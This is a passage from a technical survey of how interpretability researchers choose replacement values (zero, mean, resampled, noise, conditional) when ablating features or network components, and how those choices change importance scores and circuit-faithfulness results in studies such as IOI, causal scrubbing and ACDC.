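$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(g(X'_j, X_{-j}) - g(X)\right)^2\right],$$

where $g$ is the model, $X'_j$ is the new value of feature $j$ and $X_{-j}$ are the other features. If $X'_j$ comes from the whole dataset, this is zero exactly when the model doesn't depend on feature $j$, which is the property that Janzing and colleagues want. If $X'_j$ has to fit the other features, it measures only what feature $j$ adds to them. In the example with two identical inputs, that is zero for both.

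### Dependence on an input or on its information

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for conditional replacement. They describe marginal replacement as an uncontrolled experiment, because a neural network may do almost anything on inputs far from its training data.

A clear example is an outlier detector. Each data point has 20 numbers, all noisy readings of the same hidden value, which is 0 or 1. In the outliers, the first five readings show the opposite value from the other 15, so a correct explanation should rank those five highest. The detector was 100% accurate. With marginal replacement, a quarter of its explanations were wrong when there was very little noise, and two-thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Conditional replacement made far fewer errors. Marginal replacement failed because it mixes readings of 0 from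 one data point with readings of 1 from another, which creates new outliers that the detector correctly flags.

In an example about discrimination, Frye and colleagues trained a network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the "sex" column. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of people. With marginal replacement, the importance of sex fell to zero in the new network, but with conditional replacement, the two networks had similar explanations. They conclude that marginal scores can hide a bias that is still present.

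Both scores seem to capture something true about the new network. It no longer responds to the "sex" column, but its predictions still vary with sex because other columns carry much of the same information. An auditor looking for indirect discrimination needs the conditional score. But that score can't show whether a network uses the column, and it could give sex some importance even if the network had never received the column. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third kind of score that divides each feature's effect into direct and indirect parts, but computing it requires knowing the causal relationships between features.

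Conditional replacement also tends to describe the data instead of the model. Frye and colleagues show that, as a model approaches the best possible predictor, its average output after conditional replacement approaches $p(y \mid x_S)$, the probability of the label given the features that remain. They checked this with a random forest that predicted LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. The conditional scores for this forest agreed with scores from training 1,024 forests, one for every subset of the features. So conditional replacement measures much the same thing as ROAR, without the retraining.

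### What people expect an importance score to mean

Hase and colleagues argue that explanations based on unfamiliar inputs are socially misaligned, Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect. They say people expect an importance score to reflect what the model has learned to treat as evidence, not the random seed or choices the designer made before training. The seed and the designer's choices have more influence on unfamiliar inputs because the model had no similar data to learn from.

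Their example is a BERT model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with the MASK token, so the input is only MASK. The model never saw this input while learning the task, yet every importance score depends on the model's output for it. Suppose two copies of the model, trained with different seeds, both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If one copy happens to give MASK a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.9, the importance of "superb" is 0.45 in the first and 0.05 in the second, although both have learned the same thing about the word.

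This argument improves on the usual objection because it applies to a single trained model. Hooker and Mentch's 100 neural networks disagreed most where they had no data, which is good evidence for the mechanism. The claim about what people expect is weaker, because Hase and colleagues assert it without surveying anyone. Random seeds also affect predictions on ordinary inputs, so the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is one of degree.

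They next measured how strange different replacements are to a model. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, on two text datasets, removed 20, 50 or 80% of the words at random, and recorded the drop in accuracy. They tried five ways of removing a word:

- replacing it with the MASK token;
- blocking the model's attention to it, while the other words keep their positions;
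- deleting it and closing up the text;
- setting its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, to zero;
- averaging the predictions over words that a language model suggests for the gap.

MASK tokens and blocked attention reduced accuracy the least. Zero embeddings reduced it by up to 10.45 points more than MASK tokens did. Averaging over suggested words was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, although it produces the most natural text. A plausible word can still be the wrong one, just as the patches from other photographs in Blücher and colleagues' tests were natural but contradictory. The comparison was also uneven, because Hase and colleagues took a majority vote over ten random sets of removed words for the other four methods but had the compute for only a single set for this one.

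### Training on masked inputs

Counterfactual training makes damaged inputs familiar to the model before anyone explains it. Each batch contains two copies of every example with the same label, one intact and one that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the words. Across six datasets, accuracy on intact text fell by about 0.7 points on average. On damaged text, accuracy rose by up to 22.9 points and the differences between replacement methods almost disappeared. ROAR trains new models after the explanation, whereas counterfactual training lets people use, explain and test the same model.

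Counterfactual training lowered the best comprehensiveness that a random search could find on a set of yes-or-no questions from 55.8 to 31.6 points. It could also change the ranking of explanation methods. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, LIME originally had a worse sufficiency score than Anchors, which searches for a few words that keep the prediction the same (20.0 against 11.9, where lower is better). After counterfactual training, LIME scored better, with 27.1 against 31.0. Hase and colleagues infer that the usual scores look good partly because unfamiliar inputs easily push a model's confidence towards 0 or 1.

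That is probably part of the reason, but the training also changes what the model relies on. In the example with two identical inputs, a model that sometimes saw $x_1$ masked would learn to use $x_2$ as a backup. Conditional replacement would then no longer be wrong to give $x_2$ some credit. The lower scores therefore don't prove that the original model's scores were wrong. The method also doesn't help someone who has to explain a model already in use.

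In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) extend the idea to any amount of masking. They leave half of each training batch intact and mask a random share of the words, from 0 to 100%, in each example in the other half. They report no loss of performance across 16 datasets, though training took roughly twice as many passes through the data and was sometimes unstable on two artificial datasets. They also tested the models with every word masked. Only the length of the text is left then, so a sensible model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. The models trained on masked text met this standard, but ordinary fine-tuned models did not.

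No such benchmark exists for partly masked text, so Madsen, Reddy and Chandar used a statistical test that compares the model's internal activations with those on randomly masked validation text. They applied it to the masks from each explanation method. The activations consistently looked familiar only after the new training, apart from a few failures when everything was masked, which they attribute to the test. This kind of test can detect unfamiliar inputs, but passing it doesn't prove that the inputs are familiar.

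The explanations that did best were those computed by masking words, including one that searches directly for the best faithfulness score. Making inputs familiar therefore doesn't remove the circularity between explanations and metrics. The method also relies on models whose original training included a mask token, as BERT's and RoBERTa's did. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar expect the method to be harder to apply to models that generate text from left to right.

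### Choosing a comparison for a purpose

If marginal and conditional replacement answer different questions, a researcher needs a reason to choose one. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that faithfulness can't supply that reason because it is incompletely specified. It requires an explanation to be accurate about the model's behaviour, but a few highlighted words don't make a definite claim. They might mean that the prediction depends on those words, or that those words alone would be enough to produce it. Whoever designs the test has to decide which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues express eight existing metrics as different combinations of these choices, and argue that the explanation's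 use has to justify each choice. Some circuit researchers similarly hold that the choice of ablation partly defines a circuit's task.

Their case study is the notice that a US lender must send to a rejected applicant, stating the "principal reasons" for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by replacing the applicant's values with those of an approved reference profile and using Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the features. Their example used a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile just above the approval threshold. The official guidance includes a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the notice is meant to show people where they fell short.

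Knowing the purpose of an explanation isn't always enough to choose a method. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points of risk but add nothing separately, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give the two interacting factors 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either unlisted factor would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the bank had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case, but it fails when an applicant has two problems and either is enough to trigger a penalty, because correcting only one changes nothing.

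A purpose can justify the reference profile, but the altered inputs may still be unfamiliar to the model. The bank's procedure scores imaginary applicants who combine some of the real applicant's values with some from the profile. It replaces related features together, which should avoid the most absurd combinations, but some of the remaining ones may be unlike any borrower in the data. The model's output for those applicants could depend on the seed.

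## From deleted pixels to ablated components, 2018 to 2023

Researchers must also choose a replacement value when they remove parts of a network instead of parts of its input. The choice is harder to judge in a network, because nobody can tell by looking at a neuron's activation whether it is normal for that neuron. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers tried zeros, averages, random noise and activations from other inputs, for different reasons.

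### Silencing neurons and attention heads

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether networks that memorise their training data depend more on individual units than networks that learn general patterns do. A unit is either a neuron or a feature map, which is the outputs of one filter at every position in an image. Morcos et al. fixed units at a constant value in random order and plotted accuracy against the number fixed, producing a deletion curve for units instead of pixels. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on the true labels.

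Morcos and colleagues warn in an appendix that the constant can matter a great deal, because fixing a unit at a value it rarely takes would probably ruin performance. They therefore compared zero with each feature map's average on CIFAR-10, and chose zero because the average did more damage.

A unit fixed at any constant passes on nothing about the input, so setting it to zero or to its average deletes the same information. The extra damage from the average must therefore come from the value used. Zero probably did less damage because these networks set negative activations to zero, so their later layers had often received zeros before.

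Networks can also be trained with units set to zero, as in dropout, which zeroes random units during training. Small networks trained this way lost little accuracy until the share of zeroed units exceeded the share dropped in training. But Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can become robust to dropout by copying information to several units. As with training on masked text, training with dropout may also change what the model relies on.

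They then tested the popular idea that units responding mainly to one class are especially important. Silencing these units did no more harm than silencing others, and in the CIFAR-10 networks more selective units tended to be somewhat less important (a correlation of −0.43). *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that some units matter for the accuracy of particular classes. A removal test that measures only average accuracy over all classes can miss this effect.

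Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, applied zero ablation to attention heads in transformers. They gave each head $h$ a switch $\xi_h$, which is 1 normally and 0 when the head is off:

$$\text{MHAtt}(x,q) = \sum_h \xi_h\, \text{Att}_h(x,q).$$

"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" (2019) doesn't explain why it replaces the outputs of attention heads with zero rather than another value, but zero suits its purpose. The paper tests how many heads can be deleted to make a model smaller and faster, and a deleted head adds nothing to the sum of the heads' outputs. Deleting half the heads in BERT made it up to 17.5% faster.

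In a translation model with 96 heads in its encoder (the part that reads the source sentence), removing one head at a time changed translation quality significantly in only eight cases, and in four of those quality improved. However, removing heads cumulatively from the whole model made quality fall sharply after about 20% were gone. For BERT, the sharp drop came after about 40%. A head whose removal alone has little effect may still matter once other heads are gone, much as "delightful" matters in a film review once "superb" is deleted.

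### Swapping in activations from another prompt

Zeroing a head tests whether the model needs it for anything. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) asked a narrower question, which was what parts of GPT-2 carry gender stereotypes about professions. They borrowed their method from the study of medical treatments. If a drug causes headaches and patients take aspirin for them, the drug affects health both directly and through the aspirin. Mediation analysis separates the two effects, and Vig and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 with a neuron or attention head in the role of the aspirin.

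After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. They then measured three effects on this ratio:

- The total effect is the relative change from replacing "nurse" with "man" in the prompt.
- The direct effect is the change from making that replacement while holding the neuron at its value for "nurse".
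- The indirect effect is the change from leaving "nurse" in the prompt but setting the neuron to its value for "man".

The last of these is an early form of resample ablation, also called activation patching. The replacement value is the component's real activation on another sentence. Vig and colleagues chose it to measure how much of the effect of changing the word passes through the component, not to avoid unfamiliar activations. They also note that a model can process the same sentence with and without the intervention, whereas in medicine nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

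The test of attention heads used longer sentences in which "she" was changed to "he". In GPT-2 small, swapping the attention weights of 10 heads had as much effect as swapping those of all 144.

A swap of this kind removes only the information that differs between the two prompts. If a neuron registers that the subject is a person, it may have the same value for "nurse" and "man". Swapping it would then change nothing, even if the model couldn't produce a pronoun without it. This is fine when the question is about gender, but a component with a low score can still be important to the model.

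### Noise on the embeddings

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used random noise to find where a model recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, damages the input and then looks for internal states that undo the damage. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it works as follows:

1. Run the model normally, save all its internal states, and record the probability of "Seattle".
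2. Run it again, but add random noise to the embeddings of the tokens that spell "Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" usually falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one internal state to its saved value, and record how much of the lost probability returns.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly, with ten samples of noise for each. On average, noise reduced the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 percentage points. Further tests pointed to the MLP layers there, and they concluded that these layers store facts about the subject.

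The noise follows a normal distribution whose standard deviation is three times that of the model's token embeddings. Meng and colleagues wanted the noise to hide the subject from the model, and they chose this size because weaker noise barely changed the answer, leaving little damage for a restored state to repair. Morcos and colleagues had instead preferred the replacement value that did less damage.

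They also checked whether the results depended on the type of noise. Noise that matched the mean and covariance of real embeddings had a smaller effect, as did uniform noise, but both effects were large enough for tracing. The pattern also held when they damaged the token after the subject. The result is therefore less likely to depend on one kind of noise, although all the variants still add random numbers to embeddings.

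Noise may not delete the subject at all. Each embedding in GPT-2 XL has $d = 1{,}600$ entries. If these vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the squared distance from a noisy embedding to the original is about $9d\sigma^2$, while the distance to an unrelated token is about $11d\sigma^2$. With so many entries, random variation is unlikely to reverse that order, so a program could usually identify the original token by finding the nearest embedding. Real embeddings don't fit these assumptions exactly, but the calculation suggests that noise works largely by putting the input in a form this particular model can't use. The fall in probability is then a poor measure of lost information, much like the original classifier's failure on images with randomly deleted pixels.

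Causal tracing depends less on that fall than a deletion curve does, because its main result is how much restoring each state helps. But each state is restored in a model that is otherwise processing noise. Researchers still use this method. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies noise at three standard deviations to a newer type of language model.

### A circuit for indirect objects

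The best-known circuit in a language model finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and studied how GPT-2 small performs it. They generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

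They scored the model by the logit difference, its raw score for the correct name minus its raw score for the other name. The average was 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of sentences. A simple procedure would solve the task: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" has occurred before, others use this signal to steer attention away from "John", and a third group, the name movers, attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output. The circuit also includes heads that make the correct answer less likely and backup heads that copy the name only when the usual name movers are missing.

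To find these heads, they worked backwards from the output with path patching. This method replaces what one head sends along chosen paths, such as its direct path to the output, with what it sends on another sentence. The other sentence has the same template but three different names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". They call the set of such sentences ABC, and because no name occurs twice in them, they have no single correct answer.

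To test the finished circuit, they ablated the heads outside it by replacing their activations with averages rather than with activations from single sentences. They rejected zero because it is an arbitrary value and because later parts of the model may rely on a head's average output as a constant term in their calculations. Zero ablation had also given them noisy results.

Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average activation over IOI sentences could still signal that a name had occurred twice. Averaging over ABC sentences removes that signal. Wang and colleagues also calculated a separate average for each template to preserve the grammar, because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

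They set three criteria for the circuit. In the formulas, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, $K$ is a set of heads to remove from it, and $F$ is the average logit difference.

- Faithfulness means that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. It was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's score.
- Completeness means that $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ stays small for every $K$. If the model has a second mechanism outside the circuit, removing the first will cripple the circuit but not the model.
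- Minimality means that every head in the circuit makes a clear difference after the removal of some set of other heads. All did, although some changed the score by only about 1% of the original.

There are too many possible sets $K$ to test them all. The circuit passed with random sets and with whole groups of related heads, but failed when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst sets, where the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole score. A simpler circuit without backup heads or heads that oppose the answer was slightly more faithful than the full one, with a gap of 0.1. Choosing by faithfulness alone would have meant picking a circuit that leaves out heads the model uses. The tests also left every MLP layer intact, although the model can't do the task when all MLP layers after the first are ablated.

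Wang and colleagues also ran a test without ablation. If the model finds the answer by looking for a repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. In one test passage, John and Mary go to the store, a separate sentence adds "Mary had a good day", and the last sentence stops just before naming the person John gives some milk to. With both names repeated, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not explain the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. Still, the objection that ablation creates unfamiliar activations does not apply here, because the test only used ordinary English sentences.

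### What each value deletes

To see how the replacement values differ, suppose that an activation is 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half, and that the model outputs it directly. The activation is a constant 5 plus a part that is either −1 or +1, and only that second part carries information about the input.

| Ablation | Value written in | Change in output when the activation is 6 | Change in output when it is 4 | Mean squared change |
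|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −6 | −4 | 26 |
| Mean | 5 | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| Resample | 4 or 6 | −2 or 0 | 0 or +2 | 2 |

When the activation is 6, zero ablation changes it by 6, mean ablation by 1, and resampling by either 0 or 2. Zero ablation deletes both the constant and the varying part, so most of its effect comes from the constant. The other two methods keep the constant. Mean ablation deletes the varying part, while resampling replaces it with the varying part from another input, which may or may not match the original.

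For any activation that the model outputs directly, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the mean squared change is $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$ for zero ablation, $\sigma^2$ for mean ablation and $2\sigma^2$ for resampling. The value for resampling is twice that for mean ablation because resampling adds misleading information as well as deleting the right information. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 3 would give a mean squared change of 9 without deleting any of the original activation.

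In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) describe both mean and resample ablation as deleting information that varies across a chosen reference set of inputs and keeping what is constant. The choice of inputs therefore matters as much as the choice between the two methods. If the reference set contained only inputs on which the activation is 6, both methods would always replace the activation with 6. This would change nothing on inputs where the activation is already 6 and add 2 to the output on the others.

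### Causal scrubbing

The fullest argument for resampling comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 series of posts by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues. Redwood Research takes the claim that a component doesn't matter to mean that its activation contains no information relevant to the task. The model may still depend on the activation's usual range of values, and replacing the activation with an enormous number would in practice wreck the model. Resampling, which substitutes the component's activation on a random input, tests the claim because it keeps the usual range but breaks the link to the current input.

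They give three reasons against zero and mean ablation. The first is that these methods "take your model off distribution in an unprincipled manner". Even the mean of real activations can be a value the component never produces, like the 5 in the example above.

The second is that they "can have unpredictable effects on measured performance". Suppose a model happens to predict larger numbers when an irrelevant component is set to its average. Mean ablation will then make the component look useful on examples where the model usually guesses too high, and harmful on examples where it usually guesses too low.

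Their third reason is that zero and mean ablation "remove variation and thus present an inaccurate view of what's happening". They imagine a model trained with dropout that normally uses one component but switches to a backup when the first outputs zero. If the first component's average output is also zero, both zero and mean ablation will trigger the backup, and the component will look irrelevant. With resampling, the model keeps using the first component, which now carries the wrong information, so performance falls.

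Redwood Research also objects to the noise in causal tracing because it takes the model off-distribution and may have no effect on activations much larger than the noise.

Causal scrubbing turns resampling into a test of a whole explanation. The explanation has to state which components matter and what each represents. The method then makes every swap that the explanation says should be harmless. Suppose that a model receives several numbers, and that component A supposedly represents whether the first number is greater than 3. The test works like this:

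1. Choose an input, say one that starts with 5.
2. Replace A's activation with its activation on another input that also starts with a number above 3, such as 8.
3. For any component that supposedly doesn't matter, use its activation on a random input.
4. Apply the same rules to everything that feeds into A, and continue back to the input.
5. Compare the model's performance with its performance before the swaps.

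Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. A broad explanation preserved 88% of the performance, where 0% is the performance with randomly shuffled labels. A more detailed explanation, which allowed more swaps, preserved 72%. They also studied induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. If "B" followed "A" earlier in a text, these heads predict "B" after the next "A". A simple account of the heads recovered 35% of the performance, and an expanded account that included more paths for information recovered 86%.

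It isn't obvious how good a score of 86% is. One author commented some months later that they regretted assuming they knew what such numbers meant. A later comment describes the main contribution as negative results about interpretability, which led the team to stop working on it. These doubts are about how complete the explanations were, and they don't much weaken the case for resampling.

However, resampling can produce combinations of component outputs that never occur on real inputs. Suppose two components always output the same value, +1 half the time and −1 the other half, and the model multiplies them, so its output is always 1. Mean ablation of one component replaces its value with 0, so the model outputs 0. Resampling one component leaves the model's output at 1 half the time and changes it to −1 otherwise, because the two components then have different values.

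Resampling keeps each component's value within its usual range, as Redwood Research intended, but it breaks the relationship between the components, just as a test might pair a very tall man's height with a child's weight. Resampling is a form of marginal replacement and shares this drawback. Conditional replacement would choose a value that agrees with the other component, so the output would stay at 1 and the component would look irrelevant.

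The result also depends on whether researchers swap components together. If both activations come from the same other input, they still match and the output stays at 1. If they come from two different inputs, the output is −1 half the time. Causal scrubbing uses one random input for all the supposedly irrelevant components that feed directly into the same component. This avoids some impossible combinations, but not those between a swapped component and one that keeps its original activation. Redwood Research acknowledges that breaking the correlation between two components can also reduce harmful variation, which makes a wrong explanation look better.

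### Automating the search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, used resampling to find circuits automatically. Their algorithm, ACDC, needs a set of prompts that trigger the behaviour and a matching set of corrupted prompts that don't. For one task, the prompts look like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. The corrupted prompts don't favour any particular ending.

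ACDC starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. At each component, it tries cutting the incoming edges one by one. Cutting an edge means giving the component the activation from the corrupted prompt along that edge. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the circuit so far and $H_{\text{new}}$ the circuit without the edge, ACDC removes the edge for good when

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau.$$

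The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the model's. The threshold $\tau$ sets how much extra error is acceptable, so a higher threshold tends to give a smaller circuit. On the task with years, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

Conmy and colleagues give two reasons for resampling. They cite Redwood Research's argument that zeros and averages are too far from activations that could really occur, and they add that more interpretability projects had used resampling. The second reason is about convention and comparability, and is not evidence that resampling is more accurate. They also repeated all their experiments with zeros.

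Zeros worked better than resampling on two of the test models. These were tiny transformers that a program called tracr had compiled from known algorithms, so their correct circuits were certain. ACDC performed poorly on both with resampling, but with zeros it recovered the circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero. One possible reason is that zero is a natural value for "no signal" in a compiled model, which may not be true of a trained one.

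Researchers had found the other circuits in the comparison using similar swaps. When ACDC agrees with those circuits, part of the agreement may come from the shared method, as when an explanation and a removal metric use the same fill. The compiled models avoid this circularity, and results on them were better with the replacement value that Conmy and colleagues liked less. Two tiny artificial models are too few to show which value is better in general, but they are evidence against treating resampling as the right choice everywhere.

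### Noise against resampling

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) directly compared two ways of damaging the input, noise and resampling. The noise condition added noise at three standard deviations, as in causal tracing. The resampling condition replaced the key words with similar ones, such as a different subject of the same length. In both conditions, Zhang and Nanda copied activations between the normal and damaged runs to see which activations mattered.

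For factual recall, they built a dataset of 145 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair have the same number of tokens but different answers, and both are ordinary text, so each can serve as the damaged version of the other. GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer an average probability of 49.0%. They also ran both methods on the IOI task, where they added the noise to the second mention of the repeated name.

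Replacing words gives the experiment a specific wrong answer, so researchers can measure how much more likely the model is to give one answer than the other. Noise doesn't supply a wrong answer, so Zhang and Nanda used the one from the replaced prompt to score both conditions, which kept the comparison fair. In several settings, changing the corruption or scoring method changed which parts of the model seemed important. Miller and colleagues cite Zhang and Nanda's warning that zeros and noise can take a model far off-distribution.

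Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally recommend patching activations between two prompts, one normal and one corrupted. Researchers can patch corrupted activations into the normal run to find what breaks the behaviour, or normal activations into the corrupted run to find what restores it. They warn that results obtained with noise depend heavily on its strength. They mention as a secondary advantage that using two prompts keeps activations closer to ordinary ones.

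They also point out a limit of swapping activations. If two prompts differ only in whether the answer involves Angela Merkel or Joe Biden, the swap will reveal components that distinguish the two, but not components that register that the answer is a political leader, because both prompts have that in common. Finding those would take a different pair of prompts.

No single method had become standard by 2023. Miller and colleagues list the procedures used in seven studies, including those of Vig, Meng, Wang, Conmy and their colleagues, and no two are the same. Zero ablation is still used. Li and Subramani used it for their main experiments in 2026, then repeated them with averages instead of zeros and reached the same conclusions.

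## How the ablation method changes a circuit's score

With no standard procedure, two teams can test the same circuit and report different scores. Miller and colleagues studied how different the scores can be by re-testing three published circuits in several ways. They describe an ablation test by six choices:

- the granularity, meaning the size of the pieces into which researchers divide the model, from whole layers down to single neurons;
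- the type of component, which can be a node (such as a head or an MLP layer), an edge, or a whole path from input to output;
- the replacement value;
- the token positions, which can be all of them or only those that the circuit specifies;
- the direction, which is either to destroy the signal in a normal run or to restore it in a corrupted one;
- the set, which is either the circuit or everything outside it.

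This is how they classify seven earlier studies:

| Study | Granularity | Component | Value | Positions | Direction | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes (Vig and colleagues) | Heads, neurons | Node | Resample | All | Restore | Circuit |
| Factual recall (Meng and colleagues) | Layers | Node | Resample | Specific | Restore | Circuit |
| Python docstrings | Heads | Node | Resample | All in the test, specific in the search | Restore | Circuit |
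| Indirect objects (Wang and colleagues) | Heads | Node in the test, path in the search | Mean | Specific | Destroy | Outside |
| ACDC (Conmy and colleagues) | Heads, MLPs | Edge | Resample | All | Destroy | Outside |
| Later years ("from 1517 to 15") | Heads, MLPs | Path | Resample | All | Destroy | Outside |
| Athletes and their sports | Heads, MLPs | Path | Resample | Specific | Destroy | Outside |

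Even the last three rows, which are nearly identical, differ in whether they cut edges or longer paths, or in the positions where they cut.

The choices in the last two columns affect how strict the test is. Suppose a researcher runs the model on a corrupted prompt and restores the normal activations of the circuit's heads. Those heads pass the restored signal to every later component, including those outside the circuit, so the model may still give the right answer even if the circuit is incomplete. Running the normal prompt and cutting every edge outside the circuit is stricter, because the signal can then travel only through the circuit.

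### Re-testing the circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues' circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference when they ablated the other heads with averages over ABC sentences and treated each token position separately. Miller and colleagues varied these settings:

- Ablating edges instead of heads raised the score substantially.
- Resampling from ABC sentences instead of averaging over them lowered it. The difference was statistically significant for heads but not for edges.
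- Ablating at every token position, instead of only the positions the circuit specifies, lowered it.
- Averaging over more ABC sentences raised it.

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others gave scores below 0%. A negative score means that the circuit favors the wrong name. A score above 100% isn't a success either, because the circuit then favors the right name more strongly than the full model does. The median score was well over 100% in the test closest to Wang and colleagues' own hypothesis, which specifies both edges and positions.

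The score also depends on whether one averages over the prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3.0 and 1.0. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which here gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Dividing first also gave much higher percentages on the real data.

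Scores varied widely between prompts, with an interquartile range of up to 50 percentage points and a few scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. These extremes probably come from prompts on which the full model rates the two names almost equally likely, so the calculation divides by a number close to zero. The interquartile range excludes such outliers, so they are less likely to explain its width. A circuit can average near 100% while being far too weak on some prompts and far too strong on others, so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

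The other two circuits were also sensitive to the method. One completes Python docstrings in a small model with four attention layers. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, this circuit gave the right answer much more often with average activations than with resampled ones. Its discoverers had resampled whole heads. Miller and colleagues suggest that the discoverers might have trusted the circuit less if they had resampled edges, and more if they had replaced edges with averages.

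### An edge that depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues argue that when ablation methods give different scores, often none of them is clearly correct. They use a compiled model to show why. At each position in a string of letters, the model outputs the share of letters so far that are "x". For "y x z x w", it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

To calculate a share, the model needs to know how many letters it has read. It gets this number from an edge between the input and an attention head in the second layer, and uses nothing else the edge carries. The third letter is third in every string, so resampling the edge from another string keeps the number the same and doesn't change the output. Zero ablation removes the number and makes the output wrong. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

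In Conmy and colleagues' tests on compiled models, ACDC found the correct circuits with zero ablation but not with resampling. This isn't good evidence that zero ablation works better, because the circuits they treated as correct were the ones needed under zero ablation. Miller and colleagues replaced these with the circuits needed under resampling. ACDC and two other search algorithms, which they had adapted to work on edges, then recovered the new circuits perfectly with resampling.

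Miller and colleagues conclude that defining a task requires choosing an ablation as well as a set of prompts. Replacing activations with zeros suits a researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Replacing them with averages suits one who wants only the part that picks the right name, given that a name comes next. But they think some choices follow from the circuit itself. If the circuit consists of edges, the test should ablate edges, and if it specifies positions, the test should too.

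The argument is convincing for the compiled model, where the edge carries one known piece of information. In a trained model, zero ablation may delete the constant information and also give later layers activations they have never received. The change in score then reflects both a different task and an artefact of those unfamiliar activations, and choosing a task doesn't remove the artefact. The argument also doesn't explain why the order of averaging should matter so much.

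### What counts as zero per cent

The zero point of a percentage score also depends on the ablation. The third circuit that Miller and colleagues tested is the one the language model Pythia 2.8B uses to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When averages replace every component's activations, the model is right about a third of the time, which is chance. When the replacements are instead resampled from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the model names that sport and is never right.

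Many researchers therefore subtract the score of the fully ablated model. Let $m$ be a measure of performance, such as the logit difference, $M$ the full model, $C$ the circuit with everything else ablated, and $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated. Normalised faithfulness is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

If the full model scores 3.5, the circuit 3.0 and the fully ablated model 0.5, faithfulness is 2.5 / 3.0, or 83%. If another ablation lowers the fully ablated model's score to −1.0 but leaves the circuit's at 3.0, faithfulness is 4.0 / 4.5, or 89%. Wang and colleagues calculated their 87% without subtracting the fully ablated model's score. Here, that method would give 3.0 / 3.5, or 86%.

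Rewriting the formula shows why the score rises:

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{m(M) - m(C)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

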